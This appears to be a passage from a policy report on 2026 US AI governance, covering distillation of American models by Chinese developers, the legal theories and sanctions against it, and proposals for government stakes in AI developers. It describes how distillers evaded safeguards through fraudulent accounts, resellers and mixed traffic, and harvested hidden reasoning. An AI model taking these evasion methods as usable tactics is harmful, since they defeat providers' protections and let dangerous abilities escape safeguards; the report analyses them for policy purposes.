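OpenAI could have won customers while Fable was offline, but it had only its older models to offer, and its new model then spent 12 days in limited release. Amazon's part is harder to judge. It is a large investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so its warning seems to have gone against its interest, which makes the warning more credible. But Amazon had also agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and it would have lost less than most of Anthropic's backers if customers had switched to OpenAI.

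Stan's claim that secrecy favours large firms is convincing when applied to knowledge of the rules, because officials showed the framework to big companies and largely left out developers of open models. Early access can also favour large firms, since a small security company outside the 20 or so approved organisations had to compete for 12 days against any approved rival. So far, though, the system has burdened the largest developers most. They would benefit from knowing the rules when a smaller company built a closed model good enough to need review and had to guess what officials wanted.

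Delay could also help Chinese developers. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, warned that limits on releases threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. In July, Anthropic estimated the American lead at six to nine months, so the 18-day delay was at most about a tenth of it. A 30-day wait for every model would shorten the lead in models on sale by one month, and the delays would not accumulate as long as developers kept training the next model during each review. Reviews would do more harm if they kept a developer's own researchers from using the model, as the June letter briefly did with Anthropic's foreign staff.

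The loss of trust abroad may do more harm than the lost time. A bank in Frankfurt that had built its software on Fable lost access to the model on a Friday night because of a dispute in Washington, and it has no assurance that this won't happen again. IAPP reported that the shutdown prompted calls in other countries for more control over their own technology. Customers can't lose a model this way if they have downloaded it, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

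Those models also limit what the United States can achieve by controlling its own. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, though they think the country could regulate it better at home. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) still sees a use for controls at the right chokepoints. But developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a letter from the Commerce Department could not get an open model from Beijing withdrawn, even if it were as good at hacking as Mythos.

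## Intellectual property and the copying of models by distillation

American developers say that Chinese companies built some of those downloadable models partly by copying American ones through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The government and a developer were opponents in the disputes over Claude and Fable, but both sides want to stop foreign rivals from distilling American models. No law clearly forbids the practice.

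### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer has a strong "teacher" model answer a large set of questions, discards the poor answers and trains a "student" model on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen, and could reuse them without querying OpenAI's models again.

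A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Suppose after "The bank raised its" the teacher gives "rates" 60%, "forecast" 25% and "dividend" 15%. A developer distilling its own model can use all three numbers. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) is the student's, training reduces −Σ p(w) log q(w), which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher produced. If that word is "rates", the example can only teach the student to make "rates" more likely. The outsider needs many answers to learn the other words' probabilities, which is one reason copying a model through a commercial service takes so many exchanges.

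The most valuable outputs are often the reasoning steps that many models write before they answer, because a student model trained on those steps can learn the method as well as the result. Developers therefore hide or summarise this reasoning. The teacher model can also grade the student's attempts, and those grades serve as the reward signal for reinforcement learning. Distillation does not reproduce everything the teacher can do, and the student's developer still needs a lot of computing power.

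Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, and researchers also use the technique. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict customers' use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's are similar. A hospital that used a large model's answers to train a small model for sorting letters would not be competing with either company.

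### What the developers disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a month or two, so few of the accounts would have looked suspicious alone. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing timing, payment methods and subject matter across accounts. MiniMax made more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, made about 150,000, or less than 1%.

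Other developers reported similar campaigns that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers generally got access through resellers. These resellers open large numbers of accounts under false identities, mix the distillation traffic with ordinary requests and replace accounts as Anthropic bans them. Some developers instead bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

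In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger figures for five of them.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (at least) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
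| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The total of about 190 million is roughly 12 times the February figure, though part of the increase may come from better detection. Alibaba also seems to have been less concerned about being noticed. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from just over 3,500 accounts, so its average account made more requests in one day than the average February account had made in total.

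Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' output. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks probably worked with the Chinese military, had uploaded camera footage to track a single person. That customer was therefore using Claude for surveillance, although Anthropic refuses to sell to such users, and was unknowingly sending data to an American company.

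These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the developers it accuses and wants stricter controls on their chips. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers, but it hasn't published the records outsiders would need to check this. Reports from OpenAI and Google, and the White House's statement that it has its own information, make the general pattern credible. The number of exchanges is still a poor guide to how much a developer gained. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer's work.

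By October, Anthropic believed it had largely contained the problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that extraction of Claude's reasoning was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is the same range. Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so better-hidden campaigns would also look like a reduction. However, people close to the Chinese developers have since described a real slowdown.

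### Why no law fits cleanly

American developers probably own no copyright in their models' answers. A federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give the customer whatever rights exist in the output. Copyright also protects only the wording of a text, not its ideas or methods, and a student model mainly learns methods. Developers also have a reason to avoid copyright claims over distillation, because they defend their own use of other people's books and articles as fair use. In 2025 a federal judge accepted that defence for Anthropic's training on books, though not for its library of pirated copies. A developer that persuaded a court to forbid training on its outputs might weaken its own defence in the next copyright case.

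Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights and its developer's training methods qualify easily. The model's answers are harder to protect because the developer sells them to anyone, and the law expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. The model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate for protection because developers try to conceal it and distillers use tricks to extract it.

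The volume of copying might matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a company had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A federal appeals court held that taking enough of the quotes could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that 151 million answers reveal a model in the same way, but no court has settled the question. One difference is that the quotes were entries in the database, whereas a model's answers are not pieces of its weights.

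Terms of service forbid distillation most directly, but they bind only those who agree to them. A developer that buys transcripts from a reseller has never accepted Anthropic's terms. Courts may also refuse to enforce terms that work like a private copyright. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a claim by the social media company X against a business that copied public posts, partly because X did not own the posts and was trying to control who could copy them. A developer that won a claim against a copier would still have to collect damages from a company whose assets are in China, where courts rarely enforce American judgments.

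The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main computer-misuse statute, punishes people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. According to Just Security's case for sanctions, the Act may fit distillation more directly than trade secret law does, because distillers used fraudulent credentials. It applies more clearly to logging in with a stolen password than to opening and paying for an account under a false name, because the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people do not break this law merely by using their access for a forbidden purpose. The case is stronger once a developer has told a company to stay out and blocked it. Even then, the Act would punish only the unauthorised access, so a conviction would not stop anyone from using or giving away the finished model. Prosecutors could also rarely bring the defendants to an American court.

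Distillation is quite different from ordinary trade secret theft. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. Ding had copied information into a notes application on a work laptop, turned it into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. At the time Ding was working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which Ding had founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

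Google could identify particular documents, Ding had a duty to keep them confidential, and he lived in California. His lawyer argued that files open to thousands of employees were not secret, but the jury disagreed. That argument would be much stronger for answers that a company sells to millions of customers. No comparable file passes from Anthropic to Alibaba when Claude answers a question about software, and Claude was designed to give such answers.

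### Whether unauthorised distillation is theft

American officials and developers often use the word "theft" anyway. To justify it they have to defend roughly these premises:

1. Developers create a model's abilities at great expense, so the abilities belong to them.
2. They sell answers on condition that nobody uses them to train a competing model.
3. The distillers knew this and used false identities to get round it.
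4. The abilities they copied are worth far more than anything they paid.
5. It is theft to take something valuable from its owner by deception and without permission.

The second and third premises are well supported, if Anthropic has described the accounts accurately. The fourth is plausible, since companies would be unlikely to send millions of requests a day for something they could make as cheaply themselves. The first is much weaker, because people do not automatically own whatever they spent a lot of money creating. If a chef spends years developing a menu, a competitor may still eat at the restaurant, work out the recipes and cook the same dishes across the street. It is legally unsettled whether a model's abilities are more like the menu or more like the files on Google's servers.

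If Moonshot opened one account in its own name, paid the full price and trained on the answers, it would still break Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic would lose just as many customers to the resulting model. But most people would call this a breach of contract rather than theft. "Fraud" is therefore a better word than "theft" for the use of false identities and stolen payment cards. However, the victim of a fraud can usually recover what it lost on the service, while developers want protection for the model.

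The objection that outputs are not secrets defeats the theft claim for ordinary answers but not for hidden reasoning, which developers treat as secret. Another objection is that American developers built their own models by copying other people's work without asking. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". A Just Security article calling for sanctions replies that scraping websites is different from running tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American developers in American courts, and that the distillers belong to an adversary nation. The point about courts has some force, because Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated books. A novelist whose work Anthropic used without permission might still think the company inconsistent for insisting on consent. The objection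 about copying is a good answer to developers who claim a moral right to their models' abilities, but the government's interest in keeping those abilities out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems doesn't depend on how the developers behaved.

Anthropic argues that distillation is a security problem because a student model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. In one case it reports, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. This is a reason for the state to care about distillation. But the danger comes from what a model can do, and a rule against copying would not stop a Chinese developer from releasing an unsafe model that it had trained entirely by itself.

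Critics also suspect that enforcement would protect high prices. Chinese developers often give their models away, and many businesses and universities use them because American ones cost too much. If the government imposed sanctions on those developers for distillation, American companies would face less competition, and a policy adopted for national security could become regulatory capture. The usual reply is that nobody will pay for frontier research if rivals can copy the result within months. Patent law rests on the same reasoning, but it requires inventors to publish their methods and limits protection to about 20 years, while terms of service carry neither condition. One compromise would be to protect models for a year, which would preserve most of the reward if Dean Ball is right that developers earn their best margins in the few months before competitors catch up. None of the American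 proposals includes a time limit.

China's government rejects the accusation. In April its embassy in Washington called it "pure slander". In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. The technique is standard, but American officials can reply that this does not excuse gaining access to a model by illegitimate means. The offer to act on theft is less risky for Beijing than it appears, because American law has not established that taking a model's outputs is theft. Chinese regulators would find it harder to dismiss a complaint about stolen payment cards and false identities.

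### What the government does for the developers

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised that the administration would share information with developers, help them coordinate, work out best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought these steps reasonable but weak, and compared them with two decades of ineffective responses to Chinese intellectual property theft. The memorandum did not mention stricter chip controls, perhaps because President Trump was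 about to meet Xi Jinping.

The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify which foreign entities had extracted abilities from American models and who had supplied their accounts. Officials would publish the names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the departments that manage the Entity List would vote on whether to add them there too. The president could choose to freeze their property. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. Otherwise it needs separate votes in the full House and the Senate, and it lapses if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

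Without waiting for the bill, the executive branch issued an advisory on September 8 that named six Chinese firms and accused them of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Two days later, Anthropic published its list of seven. An advisory carries no penalty, but it will make it harder for cloud companies and resellers to plead ignorance if they keep serving the named firms.

Developers also want to warn each other about fraudulent accounts, so that Anthropic, for example, learns of a network OpenAI has banned before it moves to Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report that doubts about antitrust law limit what they exchange. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the essay's author, has asked the competition authorities for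 guidance like their 2014 statement that antitrust should not block the sharing of cybersecurity information. The case for sharing technical signs of fraud is strong, but officials would need to keep competitors from agreeing on which customers to refuse. Under such an agreement, a small business in Singapore that shared a reseller with Moonshot could lose access to every leading model at once.

The sanctions proposed in Just Security would escalate in stages. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List. A presidential order could then forbid American cloud companies to supply them with computing power for training, and sanction individual executives and account resellers. If the copying continued, the Treasury would freeze the developers' assets and cut them off from American business. At each stage, the government would state what the developers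 had to do to get the measures lifted. The argument is that distillers now gain a great deal and risk almost nothing, so technical defences alone will not change their behaviour.

Zhipu's case is some evidence against relying on the Entity List. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and 17 months later Zhipu was distilling Claude. But a company already on the list has less to lose, so the case is weak evidence about whether the threat of listing would deter Moonshot. The threat has not been very credible. The Commerce Department left approved listings unpublished during the trade truce, and its November additions were for suspected chip diversion, not distillation. China could also retaliate by restricting rare earths.

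American businesses would also bear some of the burden. Cloud companies have complained about the checks the House bill would require, and full sanctions would create difficulties for American firms whose products run on Chinese open-weight models. To judge whether the benefits justify these burdens, officials need evidence that doesn't come only from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What slowed the Chinese developers

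Two Reuters investigations published in November provide such evidence. For the first, reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2025 Alibaba's researchers described using two OpenAI models to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used an OpenAI model to plan how several AI agents should divide programming work, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. Companies have also developed software to automate distillation. The government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but the documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

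The review shows how widespread the practice is, but not how much it has helped. Researchers who publish the name of their teacher model are not running a covert campaign, and the examples in their papers involve thousands of answers, not millions. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The July estimate by Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra implies that distillation advanced Chinese developers by six to nine months, but Anthropic is an interested party and has not published a calculation behind the estimate.

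The second investigation found that the developers' safeguards were having an effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by The Business Times, reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy.

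The same sources also blame chip limits, and the dates help to separate their effect from that of the distillation safeguards. The American rule on renting chips in overseas data centres took effect on November 19, too late to explain much of Z.ai's failure to meet a November target. Before the rule, Z.ai still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, so the safeguards and all its other problems had together delayed it by perhaps a month. The source thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, a further delay of up to three months or more. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing entirely. On these figures, chip limits could delay Chinese models longer than the distillation safeguards have so far.

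| Developer | Effect of distillation safeguards so far | Possible effect of the limits on overseas chips |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Part of a delay of about a month | A further delay of up to three months or more |
| Moonshot | Slower work, by an unknown amount | At least six more months between major releases if it loses all access |

However, the chip figures are forecasts, and Moonshot's is for the worst case. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly opened a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. All these accounts come from a few unnamed people, and managers whose models are late may prefer to blame the US government rather than their own engineers. Z.ai was also able to release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in late November, and says a new design lets the model perform as well as others three or four times its size.

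DeepSeek's V4 gives clearer evidence about chips because its troubles came before Anthropic's new safeguards. According to Uren, V4 was late because DeepSeek tried and failed to train it on chips from China's Huawei, then went back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. Better access to Claude would not have made the Huawei chips work, although it might have helped DeepSeek get more out of its Nvidia chips.

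Limits on chips give a developer more reason to copy by distillation, because a good set of answers from another model saves some of the computing it would otherwise spend on trial and error. But the developer still needs chips to train the student model, and Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation therefore depends on advanced chips. The company uses this argument to defend export controls. It says people wrongly take the success of Chinese models as evidence that the controls have failed, because those models owe much of their progress to American models.

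That defence is easier to test now than it was when developers could distil freely and anyone could attribute a good Chinese model to copying. If the safeguards have removed 90% or more of the data and Chinese developers still stay within six to nine months of the frontier, distillation can't have mattered as much as Anthropic and the US official believe. If they fall behind, the cause will be less certain, because the chip rule came into force only weeks after Anthropic announced its results. Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta complicates both interpretations, because a developer that loses access to one model may need only one other good model to distil from.

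## Government shareholdings, guarantees and nationalisation

The US government helps protect developers' income from foreign copiers by acting against distillation. It could also claim part of that income by owning shares in the developers, or promise to cover lenders' losses if the income does not materialise. OpenAI has raised both ideas with officials, and in June 2026 President Trump spoke favourably of government shareholdings.

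### Forms of public financial support

| Form | What the state does | What it can lose | What it can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchase commitment** | Promises to buy a product, often before it exists | The price of something it may no longer need | What it buys and how much | A US order in July 2020 for 100 million doses of Pfizer's Covid vaccine, for $1.95 billion |
| **Subsidy** | Gives money or a tax break and expects no repayment | The whole sum | The conditions of the grant | Up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's factories in Arizona |
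| **Backstop** | Promises to cover losses or guarantee loans if private financing fails | Everything it has guaranteed | The conditions of the guarantee | US guarantees for up to $1.5 billion of loans to the carmaker Chrysler, from 1980 |
| **Minority stake** | Owns less than half of the shares | What it paid for them | Whatever its votes can influence | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel |
| **Special voting share** | Holds a "golden share" with a veto over named decisions | Little or nothing | The named decisions | The US government's golden share in US Steel |
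| **Full ownership** | Owns the whole company | The price and any later losses | Everything | The British defence ministry's purchase in 2021 of Sheffield Forgemasters, which makes parts for nuclear submarines |

Control generally increases down the table, but financial risk doesn't. US Steel gave the government a golden share to win approval for a merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. According to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026), the share lets officials veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A backstop requires no spending at first, but guaranteeing a $100 billion loan puts more public money at risk than buying $50 billion of shares.

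In August 2025 the US government exchanged $8.9 billion, mostly grants that Intel had already won under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for 9.9% of the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it has less formal influence than a pension fund with the same number of shares.

In practice the government's influence comes from its contact with other companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby discuss a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Other chip shares had also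 risen, but by much less. The government can't easily realise this gain, because selling a large block of shares would push the price down and signal that it had stopped supporting the company.

The Council's Jonathan Hillman has tracked about 30 such investments, made by several departments since January 2025 and worth $26.7 billion in total. The largest was in Intel. In the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government took about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, then sold its last shares within about five years. Hillman told Patterson and Mallaby that officials now give very little thought to how they will sell. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Intel argue that the government is not allowed to become part-owner of a listed company unless Congress authorises it.

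### From a "backstop" to a public stake

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, investors and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop" that would make borrowing cheaper, but withdrew the word within hours after a hostile reaction. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because several other companies could replace any developer that failed. Sam Altman said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But OpenAI had already asked the White House for such guarantees in March 2025.

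Altman had also been pitching public ownership to the administration since early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "Public Wealth Fund", which would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households.

On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a far larger plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). The government would get voting shares and board seats. Altman asked to meet Sanders that week and said he supported public ownership but couldn't accept 50%, according to Cappelletti and Kim (2026).

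Trump joined the discussion on June 5. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes him on the idea that "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". He added that his economic views and Sanders's were not so far apart. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, disagreed with both. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also warned against nationalisation.

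On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need an act of Congress. The Intel deal used money and powers from the CHIPS Act, and no similar law covers AI developers. Even if OpenAI donated its shares, the Constitution would require Congress to approve any payment of the proceeds from the Treasury to households.

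In June, Anthropic was not in talks about giving shares, according to an unnamed source cited in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). It did support a related idea in a policy paper, which proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts" with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. These accounts would give people capital before AI changed their incomes, without requiring the state to own the shares. Anthropic may since have moved closer to OpenAI's position. *THE BIG AI COMPANIES ARE SETTING THE STAGE* (Mark, 2026), a blog post hostile to the industry, reported in late October that Dario Amodei wanted the public and the government to have a "stake". This is weak evidence, because "stake" can mean shares or a say in decisions.

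As of early December, neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced an agreement. Since the summer, the argument has shifted from sharing AI's profits to covering its losses. In August, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis urged Democrats not to bail out the industry if it collapsed (*An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI developers (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). He was talking about responsibility for harm, so his refusal doesn't settle what he would do about unpaid debts.

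In November Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company's shares soared. Critics considered this a first bailout. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported warnings from Sanders and the former labour secretary Robert Reich that the episode could prepare the way for a rescue at taxpayers' expense. But Trump seems to have used his political influence and no public money. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use "bailout" for a bill that they say is full of gifts to the AI sector. Easier permits would lower developers' costs, but if a data centre lost money, its owners and lenders would still bear the loss.

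### What 5% of OpenAI would be worth

At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of the company is worth $62.5 billion, or about $183 for each of the roughly 342 million US residents.

| Stake | Value | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its March valuation, $852 billion | $42.6 billion | about $125 |
| 5% of OpenAI at its latest valuation, $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | about $183 |
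| 5% of Anthropic at its listing, $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | about $219 |
| 50% of OpenAI at its latest valuation | $625 billion | about $1,830 |

To last, a fund would pay out only part of its value each year. With a 4% annual payout, the OpenAI stake would provide about $7 per person a year, whereas Alaska's fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. To pay every American $1,000 a year at that rate, a fund would need about $8.6 trillion, more than three times the combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mallaby considered a broader plan in which the government takes 5% of the 12 largest companies with a connection to AI, including Apple, and gives the shares to people under 18. Each would receive a one-time grant of shares worth a little under $20,000, which he thought far too little to make up for a damaged career.

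If OpenAI's donated shares carried ordinary votes, the government would have 5% of the votes and could almost never decide a question alone. It would have even less say over who runs the company, because the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them. A golden share with a veto over model releases would give officials far more control but pay households nothing. Sanders's plan is the only American proposal that would provide both substantial control and substantial money for households. His tax would face challenges in court, since the owners could argue that it takes their property without compensation.

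### Whether an owner can still regulate

The central objection to a stake is that a government that owns part of a developer will protect its investment when it regulates. When the 5% proposal became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Axios pointed out that a stake would give it a financial interest in that decision. The administration approved a broad release within a week. The timing looks suspicious, but Altman had been making similar offers for more than a year, and Anthropic had already got Fable back without offering shares.

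The money alone would give officials little reason to avoid delaying a company. Suppose they expected a month's delay to cut OpenAI's value by 2%, or $25 billion. The government's 5% stake would lose $1.25 billion, about what the government spends in an hour and a half. Corporate tax already gives it a larger financial interest in successful companies. A company that pays the full 21% rate gives the Treasury more of its profit than a 5% shareholder could claim.

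However, the tax applies to Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI, whereas a stake in one company gives officials a reason to favour it. Politicians may also care more about a share price they have boasted about than about its effect on the budget, and Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf suggest that officials will promote companies the government partly owns. Charging for licences to sell chips to China creates a similar conflict of interest.

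The rescue of General Motors offers a rough test of whether state ownership makes regulators lenient. In 2010, when the government owned most of the company, the federal car-safety agency considered investigating faults later traced to defective ignition switches, and decided not to. More than 100 people died in crashes linked to the switches. But the agency had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no shares, so ownership isn't needed to explain its leniency. Officials who regulated OpenAI might be lenient whether or not the government owned a stake, but a stake would make it harder for them to show that they had judged a model fairly.

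Altman's plan for equal contributions would remove much of the reason to favour one leading developer over another. The state would still have a reason to favour all of them over newcomers and free open-weight models, which reduce their profits. An independent fund with non-voting shares would help further, though Hillman thought that expecting a fund to be protected from politics might be unrealistic. Individual accounts like those Anthropic supports would separate ownership from regulation more completely.

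Supporters reply that sharing profits would align the public's interests with the industry's. Many Americans face higher electricity bills or fewer job openings because of AI, while most of the gains go to investors. If AI makes capital more valuable and labour less so, people without shares will fall further behind. Public research and export controls also helped the developers succeed, which gives taxpayers some claim to a return. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, add that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends", or benefits to democracy.

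A stake that pays $7 a year won't convince a laid-off call-centre worker that AI is going well. But if the stake were large enough to matter to household budgets, millions of voters would lose money whenever the government delayed a model, and they would complain to politicians. Sharing profits could then make the public less willing to support safety rules.

A tax could share profits without making the state a shareholder. Axios lists proposals to take a percentage of companies' pre-tax income or to charge for every token, the small unit of text that models process. An income tax would raise little from OpenAI today because the company loses money, whereas its shares already have value and would gain if investors expected large profits later. That is the best argument for shares over taxes, but the government would have to sell some shares or wait for dividends before it had cash to distribute.

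### If a large developer failed

A stake could also encourage lenders to expect a rescue. Before 2008 the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed cheaply because investors assumed the government would stand behind them, even though their bonds stated that they had no government guarantee. When the companies ran out of money, the government took control of both and supported their debts. The government could lose at most $62.5 billion on its OpenAI shares, but the company had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments in July, according to a report cited by Deutscher. If the state felt obliged to honour those commitments, it would risk more than ten times the value of its shares.

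Mallaby suspects that this is part of the attraction for OpenAI. He thinks investors would see the offer as a sign that the government supports Altman and will help the company win business, which would make its planned stock-market listing easier. OpenAI has since postponed the listing and struggled to raise money, so such a sign would help. But Altman first proposed the idea long before these troubles, when private investors were eager to fund the company.

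Hillman judges public investments by whether the field is strategically important and short of private money. He defends the Commerce Department's purchase of shares in nine quantum-computing companies on both grounds. OpenAI clearly meets the first condition but has raised over $130 billion this year, and he has compared its offer to political insurance. Sacks's argument that rivals would replace a failed developer still holds for the models, but it is less reassuring about the debts, because a default by OpenAI could hurt chipmakers, cloud companies and banks at the same time.

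Opposition to a rescue is unusually broad. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, wants policymakers to prepare now to refuse one, and Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis make a similar case from the left. On the right, Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, recalls how the bailouts of 2008 and 2009 helped to create the Tea Party, and warns that another could come in 2027. But politicians often oppose bailouts only until a crisis begins. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue for the banks. Share prices fell sharply that afternoon, and the House passed a revised version four days later.

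If Congress did rescue a developer, it could demand shares in return and let existing investors take most of the losses, as General Motors' shareholders did in 2009. In the Chrysler rescue, the government received warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), which it later sold at a profit. A guarantee without shares would be the worst option for taxpayers, because they would cover a failed developer's losses and gain nothing if it recovered.

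### Control without ownership

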